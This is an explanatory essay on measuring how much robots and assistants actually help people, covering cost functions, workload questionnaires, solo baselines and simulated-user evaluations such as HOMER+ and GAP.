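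speedup = 1/(1 − *r*) − 1 = *r*/(1 − *r*)

Relative helpfulness is the speedup divided by one plus the speedup. In the pie example, the robot has a relative helpfulness of 1/3 and a speedup of 1/2, so "a third less time" and "50% faster" describe the same robot. The two numbers are close when the robot helps only a little (a relative helpfulness of 0.05 is a speedup of about 0.053) and far apart when it helps a lot (0.9 is a speedup of 9). Comparing results across papers therefore requires knowing which measure each paper uses.

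The conversion works for a single task but not for an average over several. Suppose that two jobs each take ten minutes alone, and that a robot halves the time for one and doubles it for the other. The speedups are 1 and −0.5, which average to 0.25, so the robot appears to make the person 25% faster. The relative helpfulness scores are 0.5 and −1, which average to −0.25. The negative average is correct, because the person spent 25 minutes on jobs that would have taken 20 alone. Speedup has no upper limit but cannot fall below −1, so an average speedup overstates the helpfulness of a robot that is sometimes very useful and sometimes gets in the way.

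Averaging relative helpfulness across jobs of different lengths can also mislead, because a short job counts as much as a long one. Calculating a single ratio from the total costs avoids this.

### Tests with people

Researchers had measured reductions in people's effort before anyone defined *H* for robots. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014) tested one assistant that helped people do tasks in two game-like computer environments and another that helped them find folders on a computer desktop. Effort fell substantially in all three settings. But software that suggests folders can't physically get in a person's way as a robot can, so we can't conclude much about robots from these results.

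Freedman and colleagues planned to repeat their experiments with people and to compare *H* with people's ratings of how helpful a robot was. Two projects soon afterwards did part of this by calculating costs for simulated people and separately asking real people for their opinions.

*Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) uses a measure called the cost differential. This is *H* with the sign reversed and only the person's own costs counted, so a negative value means that the robot helped. In the paper's main example, a rescue commander has to find a medical kit somewhere on one floor of a building. A robot that knows where the kit is puts it in a wagon, shows the commander what is in the wagon, and leaves it in a particular room.

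In six simulated problems, the robot's plans cut the person's cost by between 37.5% and 80%, but these figures exclude the time the person spent waiting for the robot to finish before starting. When the robot's steps are counted too, three of the six tasks took longer than they would have if the person had worked alone, and one took equally long. In one of the slower tasks, the person's own cost fell from seven to three, a relative helpfulness of 0.57, while the whole task went from seven steps to eight. When Kulkarni and colleagues set the planner to give more weight to the waiting, all six tasks took less time than the person would have needed alone, and the person's own cost still fell by at least 37.5%.

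They then showed illustrated versions of the rescue to people online, with and without one action that revealed what the robot had done. When the robot showed the contents of its wagon, 25 of 31 people thought it was assisting, compared with 6 of 31 when it didn't. In a second study, 24 of 27 people thought the robot was assisting when it announced that certain rooms were empty, compared with 6 of 27 when it didn't. People also rated the search as much easier with the extra information, at 5.96 against 3.22 in the first study, on a scale from 1 (very hard) to 7 (very easy).

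This is a good reason to include the person's response in the definition. Moving the kit to a new room saves the commander little time if they don't know about it and search the rooms in the same order as before. But the participants only described how they would search, so the studies can't show how much time the robot would have saved them.

*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* divides the work in a similar way. The robot uses theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, to spot when someone is about to act on a false belief, such as looking for a bowl in a cabinet after someone else has moved it elsewhere. The helpfulness scores came from simulations in which a person whose plan failed searched one location after another until they found what they needed. In one condition the robot could also be mistaken, and its advice could then send the person to the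 wrong place and make the search longer.

Real people watched videos of the robot in three scenarios and answered four questions about how helpful it was. They rated the full system higher than a comparison version in all three. Pepper's hands are limited, so the researchers staged some of the actions, for instance by pausing the recording to put a phone charger in its hand. Staging is reasonable for testing whether people recognize help, but the viewers only watched, and *H* depends on the task's cost to someone who does it with the robot.

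## What counts as the person's effort

A robot that folds laundry slowly can save its owner work and still make the laundry take longer. Say that someone has 30 items to fold and needs half a minute for each, so the job takes 15 minutes alone. The robot needs a minute and a half per item and folds 16 of them in 24 minutes. In that time the person folds the other 14, gives the robot four instructions and refolds three items that came out badly. Each of these actions also takes half a minute. Here the choice of cost function determines whether *H* is positive or negative:

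| Cost function | Alone | With the robot | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by either partner | 30 | 37 | −7 |
| Makespan, in minutes | 15 | 24 | −9 |
| The person's own actions | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Folds by the person (a rough stand-in for physical exertion) | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| Minutes the person is occupied, if they can leave the robot alone | 15 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Minutes the person is occupied, if they have to watch the robot | 15 | 24 | −9 |

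This robot makes things better for someone with sore wrists but worse for someone who needs a clean shirt in fifteen minutes, so the two can disagree about whether it helps without either being wrong.

Planners usually count effort as in the top row. Freedman and colleagues explain that a plan's cost is traditionally the sum over all its actions, no matter who performs them, because planning research focuses more on solving the problem than on who contributes. By that count, dividing a job between two partners doesn't lower the cost unless together they need fewer actions than one would alone, as when two jars swap places on a crowded shelf. The steps in the pie example were closer to makespan, so a paper that reports "steps saved" without explaining how it counts simultaneous actions could mean either fewer total actions or a shorter makespan.

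### Seconds against joules

The same conflict appears with real people. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025), ten people assembled four pairs of electrical connectors with a robot arm. The person lined up the two halves of a connector, and the arm pressed them together. In one version, the person had to guide the arm by hand through every press. In another, the robot tracked the person's hand, inferred which connector was ready and pressed it, so the person had to guide the arm only if a press failed.

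With the hand-guided robot, people finished in 64 seconds on average and put 31.8 joules into moving the arm. With the tracking robot, they needed 167 seconds but only 8.9 joules. They also rated their physical fatigue lower, 1.9 versus 3.7 on a five-point scale.

Nobody assembled the connectors without a robot, so *H* can't be calculated for either version. The difference in *H* can still be calculated because both versions share the same solo baseline. The hand-guided robot's *H* is 103 seconds higher when effort is measured as time, but 23 joules lower when it is measured as energy.

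The size of the time difference depends partly on the settings. The arm ran at 30% of its maximum speed for safety, and Huang and colleagues added small random errors to its presses so that some would fail. The energy figure is probably incomplete, because the force sensor was on the arm and presumably didn't measure the effort of people moving their own hands. Their hands travelled about 12.6 metres with the tracking robot and 8.9 metres with the hand-guided one.

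A third version pressed each connector once and gave people no way to redo a failed press. Trials took 103 seconds and people never guided the arm, but an average of 1.84 presses per trial failed. The time and effort can't be compared with those of the other versions because the job was left unfinished.

### Mental workload

Keeping track of a robot can be a strain that stopwatches and force sensors don't measure, so researchers usually ask people about it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, their frustration and how well they think they performed. Researchers combine the six ratings into a score, normally from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a heavier workload. Some researchers take a plain average, while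 others weight the ratings by how much people say each one mattered in the task.

Fong, Kaber and colleagues report in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers have used the questionnaire widely with remotely operated robots, and that workload ratings generally fall as the robot becomes more autonomous. To calculate *H* this way, a researcher would have people do the job with and without the robot and subtract one score from the other.

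The score works for comparing two finished runs, but it is awkward as a cost function. It is given for a whole task, so a planner can't add it up action by action while choosing what the robot should do next. It also has no natural unit. A fall from 40 to 20 doesn't mean the person did half the work, so relative helpfulness has no clear meaning with this score.

The ratings of frustration and performance also reflect the outcome. Someone whose robot drops the finished pie will probably report a heavier workload than someone who did the same work and got to eat the pie. That report may describe their experience fairly, but it mixes success with effort, which *H* was meant to keep separate.

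People may not always fill in the form carefully, either. In one part of *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, 206 of 556 questionnaires came back with all six answers still at the form's default midpoint.

### Work that people would rather keep

People mind some kinds of work more than others. Freedman and colleagues imagine a delivery driver with a partly self-driving vehicle who likes driving on the freeway and dislikes driving on residential streets. The driver's effort could be measured by the number of miles they drive, but this would not reflect their preference. The researchers propose counting freeway driving as the least effort, doing nothing as more, and residential driving as the most.

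For example, suppose the route has 30 minutes of freeway and 20 minutes of residential streets, and each minute takes the driver 1 unit of effort on the freeway, 2 sitting idle and 4 on residential streets.

| What the vehicle drives | Minutes the person drives | Preference-weighted cost | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| The freeway | 20 | 140 | −30 |
| The residential streets | 30 | 70 | 40 |
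| Everything | 0 | 100 | 10 |

If effort is measured as makespan, *H* is zero throughout, because the trip takes 50 minutes in every case. If it is measured as the person's time at the wheel, the vehicle helps most by driving the whole way. If the measure also includes the driver's preferences, the vehicle helps most by leaving the freeway to the driver, and it does harm if it takes over only the freeway, even though that removes more than half of the driving.

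Freedman and colleagues give only the order of the three costs, which doesn't settle every case. If sitting idle costs 3 a minute instead of 2, the order stays the same, but the vehicle that drives everything now has an *H* of −40. A robot would therefore need to know how strongly the person prefers one thing to another, which is harder to learn than the order of their preferences. Those preferences may also change during the day. A driver who loves the freeway in the morning may be glad to give it up at the end of a long shift.

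### The robot that does everything

If the cost function counts only what the person does and ignores their preferences, the cost is lowest when the person does nothing. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot able to do the whole job can then reach a normalized helpfulness of 1 only by doing all of it. They worry that a robot programmed to maximize normalized helpfulness would behave like a lackey and encourage the person to be lazy and take advantage of the robot.

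This may not always be a fault. A dishwasher does most of the washing-up, and few people want to do more of it themselves. The result looks wrong when the cost function leaves out something that matters to the person, such as dinner being late because the robot is slow, or the loss of practice at baking.

Freedman and colleagues suggest counting each of the person's idle steps as effort. They argue that, under this measure, the person's effort is never zero and the robot helps most when the two split the work.

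A small model shows when that is true. Let a job consist of *N* equal actions that either partner can do in any order, one per step. The person does *h* of them and the robot does the rest. Each action costs the person *a*, and each idle step costs them *w*. As long as the person does no more than half of the work, the job takes *N* − *h* steps, and the person is idle for *N* − 2*h* of them. So

person's cost = *ah* + *w*(*N* − 2*h*) = *wN* + (*a* − 2*w*)*h*

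If an idle step's weight, *w*, is less than half of an action's weight, *a*, the person's effort rises with every action they take on, and the robot that does everything is still best. An even split is best only if *w* is more than half of *a*. Beyond an even split, the robot is the one waiting, and every further action adds to the person's effort. With ten actions that count as 1 each, the person's effort is 5 under an even split. If the robot does everything, the person's effort is 2 when an idle step counts as 0.2, and 8 when it counts as 0.8.

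So the cost of doing nothing has to be fairly large, not just above zero, to have the intended effect. The threshold is lower for slow robots, because the person has to wait longer for them. If the robot takes *k* times as long as the person for each action, splitting the work is better once *w* exceeds *a*/(1 + *k*). For the laundry robot, which takes three times as long, the threshold is a quarter of the cost of folding. In Foodworld's simulated kitchen, a step costs the same whether the cook works or stands still, so *w* equals *a* and sharing the work is always better when it can be divided.

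The difficulty is in choosing *w*. Freedman and colleagues concede that someone doing nothing is unlikely to use energy, though they do use time. How much that time is worth depends on what else they can do with it. A cook who can't start the crust until the robot brings the flour has to wait at the counter, while one whose robot is making the whole pie can go and read. One older measure of teamwork counts a person's idle time as a sign of inefficiency, and another counts their free time as a benefit. In the laundry example, the person's 13.5 minutes with nothing to do could be either idle time or free time.

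Another option is to count the robot's time as well. MICoBot, the conversational system in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, decides who should do each step by comparing how long the person and the robot would need. Its designers note that minimizing human effort alone would give the robot every step, including those it can't do. In their trials with people, one second of the person's time counted as ten seconds of the robot's, and the robot's expected time included a penalty for likely failures. The robot would therefore take on a step that needed ten seconds of the person's time if its own expected time, including the penalty, was less than 100 seconds.

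The system then divides its figure for the person's effort by the estimated probability that they will agree to help. If that probability is 50%, the same ten seconds count as 200. In one trial the estimate dropped to 5% after the person had refused twice, so the ten seconds would count as 2,000. Friendly remarks such as "thank you" raised the estimate. As a result, the robot does more of the work when someone refuses and may make more requests of someone polite. This is a sensible way to avoid pestering people, but the result no longer measures effort, because opening a package takes a reluctant person no more effort than a willing one.

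### Work that the robot adds

Whether a person is free to do other things while waiting depends largely on how long the robot can work alone. Roboticists call this neglect tolerance, the time a person can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. A related measure, interaction effort, is the effort the person needs to work with the robot. Both come from 2003 work by Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, and Fong and colleagues include them in their proposed set of common measures.

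Fong and colleagues also describe the ratio of the operator's time to the robot's. If someone spends five minutes entering a route and the robot drives for an hour, the ratio is 1 to 12. A robot that needs five seconds of attention after every minute of driving has the same ratio, but its operator could not leave the house while it worked. The total attention a robot requires is therefore not enough to show how much of the person's time it frees.

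The laundry robot's four instructions and three bad folds take up only three and a half minutes of the person's time, but they cause seven interruptions. Freedman and colleagues mention a switching cost when a person has to pause their own task to guide a robot. If each interruption takes another minute of the person's time because they lose their place in a book, they are occupied for 17.5 minutes instead of 10.5, and the robot wastes 2.5 minutes of their time instead of saving 4.5.

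Fong and colleagues divide the delay after a robot gets stuck into four parts: the time for its request to arrive, for the person to notice it, for the person to understand the situation and plan, and for the person to act. All four lengthen the makespan, but only the last two keep the person busy. A louder alarm would shorten the makespan without reducing the person's work, and might add work by interrupting them sooner.

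The most extreme case Fong and colleagues mention is the US military's use of Predator and Global Hawk drones in the early 2000s. Each drone needed many people to operate it, even though it had no pilot on board.

Experiments can hide some of this work because the researchers do it. During the MICoBot trials, an experimenter checked each physical action on a laptop before the robot could carry it out. Zhang and colleagues had an experimenter beside the emergency button, ready to take over. A household would have to supervise the robot itself or accept the risk of leaving it unsupervised. Zhang and colleagues' sessions also lasted about an hour, too short to reveal the work of charging a robot, cleaning it and keeping the floor clear for it over several months.

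#### Instructing and correcting

Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone at a desk who says, "It's dark in here." This is a request to turn on the lamp in the evening, or to open the curtains in the early morning. A robot that acts at once spares the person a question, but if it chooses the wrong action, the person has to notice the mistake, undo it and ask again in a more direct and less natural way.

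Their experiment on communication effort fits this example. When the robot understood people correctly, they reported more effort if it confirmed its understanding aloud. When it misunderstood them, the model's estimate of their effort was lower with the confirmation than without it. The difference between these two effects just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and it comes from the same small groups and doubtful standard errors as the other estimates. But the pattern makes sense if a confirmation lets people stop a mistake before the robot acts on it.

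Whether confirmations save effort overall can be put as a simple condition. Let a confirmation take *c* seconds, and let the robot misunderstand a share *q* of requests. Repairing a mistake afterwards takes *r* seconds, and correcting it at the confirmation takes *s*. Confirming every request saves time if

*c* < *q*(*r* − *s*)

If a confirmation takes five seconds, an early correction takes ten seconds and a repair takes a minute, the robot should confirm only if it misunderstands more than one request in ten. In the staged hospital task, people were preparing an injection for a critically ill patient, so a mistake would matter for far more than the time needed to repair it. That would justify confirmations even from a robot that is nearly always right, which fits the interviews, where people said they wanted confirmations when the stakes were high.

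#### Robots that ask for help

Some robots add to people's work by asking for help. For example, a robot with a broken sensor may need a bystander to find and connect a spare. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* studied such requests in a browser game with 240 people. Some wrote requests on the robot's behalf, and others tried to carry them out by steering the robot, connecting parts or fetching objects. Informed helpers saw extra information that uninformed helpers didn't, such as the names of the parts or what each control did.

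Informed helpers succeeded in 76.2% of their attempts and uninformed ones in 47.9%. Part of this gap arose because the two groups didn't receive exactly the same requests. Among the requests that went to both, the rates were 76.9% and 60.1%. The uninformed helpers also reported a heavier workload, with an average NASA-TLX score of 47.4, compared with 37.7 for the informed helpers.

The wording made a large difference when helpers had to connect two parts. Requests that only named the parts worked for 89% of informed helpers and 7% of uninformed ones. When the request also described what the parts looked like, the rates were 94% and 58%. The researchers didn't assign the wording at random, so other differences between the requests may have contributed, but a made-up name like "Vornak" is no use to someone looking at unlabelled parts.

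The effort a robot requires therefore depends on the person as well as the robot. The same request can take the robot's owner a few seconds and a guest several minutes of fruitless searching. The game didn't let players ask what a Vornak looks like, as a guest in a real home could, so its failure rates are probably higher than those in ordinary conversation. Asking also takes effort, though, and should be counted along with the repair in the total effort for the run.

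### Success per second of effort

Dividing success rate by human effort can give a higher score to a robot that succeeds less often. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* reports this ratio, averaged over its three household tasks. MICoBot scored 0.83 percentage points per second of human effort and the simpler baseline scored 1.19, even though the baseline succeeded about a third as often.

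The results for each task look quite different:

| Task | MICoBot: success | MICoBot: effort | MICoBot: ratio | Baseline: success | Baseline: effort | Baseline: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour a package into a bowl | 100% | 48 s | 2.1 | 83% | 36.7 s | 2.3 |
| Assemble a toy car | 67% | 197.3 s | 0.3 | 0% | 20.8 s | 0 |
| Pack a gift box | 67% | 37.5 s | 1.8 | 0% | 12.5 s | 0 |

All of the baseline's successes came from the package-pouring task. On the other two tasks, it used less of people's time but never finished. The overall figures divide the average success rate by the average effort, so the long toy-car task dominates MICoBot's score. Calculating each task's ratio separately and then averaging the three gives MICoBot 1.4 and the baseline about 0.8, which reverses their ranking. Each task had only six people, so neither average is strong evidence.

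Even with better data, the ratio would be a poor measure of help, because it ignores how long the job would take the person alone. A robot that asks for one second of attention and succeeds 2% of the time scores 2, better than both systems. On a ten-minute job, it would save the person 11 seconds on average, while MICoBot would save over six minutes, under the same assumptions as before about redoing failed jobs. Subtracting the person's effort from the work saved avoids this problem.

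The times in seconds are also approximate. To plan, MICoBot uses a language model to estimate how long a step would take a person, then adds walking time at 1.4 metres per second. Its designers call this a crude estimate of effort. It leaves out talking, though the person and MICoBot together started 6.5 exchanges per trial, compared with 3.2 for the baseline.

### Whether people notice what help costs them

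It would be much simpler to ask people how much effort the help took. The most direct evidence on how well this works comes from chat assistants rather than robots. People don't have to pick up what a chat assistant has dropped or wait for it to cross the room, but they do have to instruct it, read what it produces and correct it. Imai and colleagues could measure the length of those exchanges exactly.

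In a study by Imai and colleagues, the top-rated travel plans differed about 70-fold in the effort they took. To find out whether users' ratings reflected such differences, the researchers compared six kinds of rating with effort, controlling for the quality of the result as scored by a language model. If users notice the effort, they should give lower ratings to sessions that took more of it. Only satisfaction clearly followed this pattern, and the correlation was weak (−0.24). Ratings of the outcome and of speed hardly changed with effort, while users' confidence in the result rose with it (a correlation of 0.41).

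Four of the six ratings came from only 41 or 42 sessions, so people may have penalized effort slightly without the analysis detecting it. The result for confidence is harder to dismiss, but it isn't necessarily an error, because someone who has spent an hour questioning an answer may have good reason to trust it more.

The relationship between effort and quality also varied by task. Longer sessions tended to produce better work when people summarized related research (a correlation of 0.55) but worse work when they made charts from data (−0.48). Some of the extra effort on the summaries probably went into improving them, while some of the extra effort on the charts went into recovering from problems. A cost function that weights every word equally can't distinguish these two kinds of effort.

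Imai and colleagues suggest that assistants ask clarifying questions early so that users have fewer misunderstandings to repair later. They rated each session by its quality minus its cost, both on standardized scales, and compared the best quarter with the worst. Users repaired misunderstandings an average of 0.22 times per session in the best quarter and 0.83 times in the worst. This is weaker evidence for the advice than it seems, because repairs make a session longer and length lowers the rating. The assistants asked about the same number of questions in both groups, 1.81 per session, but the best sessions were shorter, so questions made up a larger share of them. The advice is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varies when the assistant asks its questions.

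People can also be wrong about whether they saved time. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced software developers took 19% longer to do their work when they used early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

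## What would have happened without the robot

The developers who wrongly believed that AI tools had sped them up did each task only once, with the tools or without them, so they couldn't compare the two times. A cook with a kitchen robot has the same problem. The cook can time a pie made with the robot, but *H* also depends on how long that pie would have taken the cook alone. Researchers estimate that time by computing the best plan for one person, timing people who work without the robot, or using a record of what the person normally does. The choice of method can change the value of *H* for the same robot.

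### The best plan for one person

When the person's solo plan is unknown, Freedman and colleagues use the lowest-cost one. The real plan can't cost less, so the resulting *H* is a lower bound. Relative and normalized helpfulness are also lower bounds, as long as the cost with the robot stays the same.

A lower bound can show that a robot helped, but not that it got in the way. Suppose the best solo plan for a pie takes nine steps, but the cook would have taken twelve alone and took ten with the robot. The estimate is 9 − 10 = −1, although the robot saved two steps.

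The bound also holds only if the run with the robot uses the real cook. In Foodworld, a search algorithm plays the cook both with and without the robot. If a perfect planner needs nine steps to make the pie alone and six with a perfect robot, the robot saves three steps, but the real cook, who went from twelve steps to ten, saved only two. Assuming a perfect person in both runs can therefore overstate the robot's help.

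The baseline also depends on what the imaginary person knows. In *Demonstrating HumanTHOR*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) had people with virtual-reality headsets look for an object in a simulated home and carry it to a given place. A robot searched too, and could send a picture and a map when it found the object, but it couldn't pick anything up. Only someone who already knows where everything is can follow the shortest possible plan, and no message can make that person faster. Against this baseline, *H* could never be above zero, even if the robot saved the real person a lot of searching. A fairer baseline, though harder to compute, would be the best search by someone who knows only what the real person knows.

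### Timing people who work alone

Wang and colleagues also tested people without a robot. They divided 18 people into three groups and gave each person ten tasks, with 90 seconds for each. People working alone succeeded 63.8% of the time, compared with 72.9% for people with a robot that explored the home by a simple rule and 91.4% for people with a robot that knew where everything was.

After discarding faulty trials, the researchers had 175 attempts, or about 58 per group. With so few, the nine-point gain from the simple robot could easily be chance, especially since each group had different people. The 28-point gain is much less likely to be. The robots helped mainly on the hard tasks, so the average also depends on how many hard tasks the test includes.

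In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) measured the solo baseline for ten household tasks in a simulated apartment. Ten people completed 40 trials in total, working either alone or with one of three helpers. If the trials were spread evenly, each task had only one solo run, so one slow person could make all three helpers look good on that task. A slow solo run matters less for ranking the helpers, because they share the baseline. The helpers ranked in the same order as in tests where a planning program played the person.

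*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that its robots made real people more efficient than they were alone. The paper describes tests with simulated people as an indication of how robots would rank with real people. A correct ranking helps someone choose between robots, but it doesn't show whether the best one is better than no robot.

Having the same person do the task with and without the robot would remove the differences between people, but would add a learning effect. Someone who has found the forks once will find them faster the second time, so half the participants should start with the robot and half without it.

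### A record of the person's routine

A robot that stays in someone's home for weeks is harder to test, because the person can't repeat those weeks without it. Researchers can instead compare the robot's actions with the person's routine.

In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, Patel and Chernova (2022) simulated household routines in which a robot had to predict which objects a person would move next, and where, if nobody helped. They asked 21 online workers at what hours of a typical day they would do things like eating breakfast or cleaning, and asked another 23 people for the steps in each activity. They then combined the answers into habits for five imaginary households and generated more than 50 days of routines for each.

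Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, produced a revised version called HOMER+. It covers three households and adds variation within each, so the same person has cereal on some mornings and oatmeal on others. They scored predictions by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted moves that the person makes) with recall (the share of the person's moves that the robot predicted):

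F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a simulation, the record contains exactly what the person would have done on the day of the test. A record from a real home covers earlier days, so it shows only what the person tends to do. For some activities, knowing this is nearly as good. In one household, the time the person used the toothpaste had a standard deviation of five minutes, and every method predicted it with an F1 of 0.97. But Patel and colleagues found many cases where the robot could observe nothing beforehand that would reveal what the person would choose, such as whether they would have cereal or oatmeal.

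HOMER+ routines also don't change over the weeks, and objects move mainly because of the recorded activities. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduces a version in which objects also end up in unexpected places for other reasons. In a real home, a visitor or a child might easily misplace them.

### Counting goals as well as effort

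A difference in cost normally assumes that the person would have pursued the same goals either way. Over a whole evening this is often false, because someone who doesn't have to wash up does something else instead. Patel and Chernova allow for this by counting the value of goals as well as the cost of actions. With Δ standing for "with the robot minus without it",

ΔV = change in the total value of completed goals

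ΔC = change in the total cost of the person's and the robot's actions

value of the robot's presence = ΔV − ΔC

The robot's own cost includes wear and electricity. Patel and Chernova consider this cost small compared with the human effort the robot can save, and often set it to zero.

A robot can raise this total by making a goal cheaper that the person would have achieved anyway, by achieving one that would otherwise have gone undone, or by freeing time that the person uses for another goal. All three can happen in a single evening. Suppose that someone has an hour, and that each minute of activity costs them one unit:

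| Activity | Minutes for the person | Value | Without the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook dinner | 40 | 100 | Person | Person |
| Wash up | 20 | 60 | Person | Robot |
| Water the plants | 10 | 15 | Nobody | Robot |
| Call a friend | 20 | 50 | Nobody | Person |

Without the robot, the best use of the hour is cooking and washing up, which has a value of 160 and a cost of 60. With the robot, the value rises to 225, and the person is still busy for 60 minutes. So ΔV is 65, ΔC is zero, and the robot's presence is worth 65 units. Of these, 20 come from sparing the person the washing-up, 15 from the plants, and 30 from the call, which is worth 50 but takes 20 minutes.

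If we measure *H* only for dinner and the washing-up, we get 20 but miss the rest of the hour. If we measure it for the person's whole hour, we get zero, because they are just as busy as before. Neither number includes the call, which is the largest benefit for this person.

Mistakes reduce the total. If the robot puts a saucepan in the wrong cupboard and the person spends five minutes looking for it the next morning, the robot's presence is worth 60 minutes instead of 65.

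The value also depends on the person's other plans. If the person has nobody to call and gets no value from the free 20 minutes, the same robot doing the same chores is worth only 35. This seems right as a measure of how much better off the person is, but it makes the result less useful for grading the robot's skill.

### A simulated person who reacts

Patel and Chernova used this comparison to test robots on the three HOMER+ households. The robots received no instructions and could only move objects. They had to predict from earlier days what the person would need. The simulated person followed the recorded routine but skipped any move that a robot had already made.

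When a robot's action didn't match the person's next planned move for that object, the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate the person's reaction. The model received the day's events so far and the moves planned for the next two hours, then chose whether the person would accept the robot's action, undo it, or redirect the object to where they would need it. The researchers also tested a scripted person who simply fetched each object at the usual time from wherever the robot had left it.

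They reported two scores, both as percentages of the moves the person would have made alone. Net actions saved is the moves the person could skip minus the extra moves they made to undo the robot's actions. Perturbed actions are moves the person still had to make, but from a place where the robot had wrongly put the object.

Two of the robots used earlier methods: SLaTe-PRO, from the 2023 HOMER+ work, and STREAK, by Bartoli, Doğan and Leite (2025). Another chose what to move by prompting GPT-4o-mini directly. Patel and Chernova's own method is GAP, short for grounding, anticipation and planning. A helper that was given the person's future moves served as an upper limit.

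| Robot | Reacting person: net saved | Reacting person: perturbed | Scripted person: net saved | Scripted person: perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| All-knowing helper | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

With STREAK, the reacting person made about 2.6 times as many moves as they would have made alone. The sample days that Patel and Chernova print contain between 62 and 68 moves, so on such a day the person would make about 100 extra moves to put things back. The researchers had already limited STREAK to two actions per ten-minute step to keep its behaviour from getting out of control.

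The researchers kept the two scores separate because they didn't know how much extra effort a misplaced object causes. But dividing net actions saved by perturbed actions gives the most effort each misplaced object can add before the robot does more harm than good. With the reacting person, GAP saves effort overall as long as each misplaced object adds less than about 1.5 ordinary moves. For SLaTe-PRO, the limit is about an eighth of a move. Looking for a bowl in the wrong cupboard could easily take more effort than that, so SLaTe-PRO may well have made the person's work harder even though its net score is positive.

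The all-knowing helper saves less than half of the reacting person's moves. It acts one ten-minute step ahead, and many of the person's moves follow each other too quickly for it to step in between them. GAP achieves about 40% of what this helper does, a comparison similar to normalized helpfulness.

### How GAP decides what to do

GAP uses a language model to sort the log of moved objects into activities, such as a cereal or oatmeal breakfast, and learns the usual steps of each. It then estimates what the person is doing now and what they will do next.

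Much of GAP's advantage probably comes from how it handles rejection. If the person undoes one of its placements, GAP becomes less likely to try the same thing again, especially on the same day. It also learns how early to act. For each kind of move, it initially acts up to 30 minutes ahead, then lengthens this window by about 1.7 minutes after each success and shortens it by about 3.3 minutes after each rejection. The window therefore settles where people reject about one move in three, which is a fairly high error rate to allow.

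With the reacting person, about a quarter of GAP's actions prepared for activities that hadn't started. These were right 53% of the time, compared with 62% for actions that supported the current activity. A more cautious robot could skip these preparations, but it would lose some of the help that is most useful to someone who hasn't yet come into the kitchen.

### Why recorded data flatter a robot

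SLaTe-PRO and STREAK looked good on recorded data, with F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677, but their scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002 with the reacting person. In this second test, a move the person could skip counts as a correct prediction, and a move they had to undo or correct counts as a wrong one.

Some of the fall comes from how the interactive test works. Even the all-knowing helper scores only 0.617 with the reacting person, less than either method scored on recorded data, so a score above 0.6 was not a realistic target. But 0.216 is far below 0.617, and STREAK's score is close to zero.

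The main reason for the rest is that in a test on recorded data, the robot's predictions don't affect what happens next. Suppose that the person is about to have breakfast and the robot wrongly predicts that the bowl will go to the sink. The prediction counts as an error, and ten minutes later the bowl is on the table as usual. In a home, the robot would have put the bowl in the sink. The person would have to fetch it, and the robot would have to make its next prediction in a kitchen unlike any in its training data.

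Patel and Chernova use a simple model to show how such mistakes can build up. The robot starts with an error rate ε₀, and each error raises the rate by *k*. After (1 − ε₀)/*k* errors, it gets everything wrong. If it starts at 10% and each error adds one percentage point, this takes 90 errors. By their formula, the robot has at least a 95% chance of reaching this point within about 1,350 steps.

This result depends on the assumption that nothing ever repairs the damage. In the paper's experiment, the simulated person put things back and the robots retrained every five days, so the model is more useful for explaining how errors can spread than for forecasting.

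Retraining can also cause problems, because the new data include the effects of the robot's own actions. The researchers tested this with the scripted person by having the robots watch without helping until the last five days. SLaTe-PRO then saved 24.2% of moves instead of 16.6%, and GAP saved 36.1% instead of 30.8%. But STREAK saved only 0.4% instead of 20.3%, perhaps because its designers built it to keep adapting to changes.

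The person's goals also can't change in recorded data. Patel and Chernova imagine someone who always makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead. A robot trained on the old breakfasts hasn't learned to help with the omelette, so the robot that does best on recorded data may not be the best one to live with. The recorded score isn't necessarily too high, though, because the person may enjoy the omelette more, and the score leaves out that benefit of having the robot.

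### How much the simulated person can show

No real people took part in Patel and Chernova's experiment, which used the language model GPT-4o-mini. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models that played customers in online customer service. It scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched real people's behaviour and judgements. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best model scored 76.0 and GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. The simulated customers were generally too cooperative, which made the service agents look more successful than they were with people.

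Moving bowls around a kitchen is a different task from returning a purchase, so the score may not carry over. But a person who is too forgiving would also make household robots look better. Patel and Chernova's instructions may instead have made the robot look worse. Patel and Chernova tell the model that undoing a move is wasteful if the person will soon need the object elsewhere, but in their first example the person undoes such a move. The model may have copied the example and undone more moves than a sensible person would.

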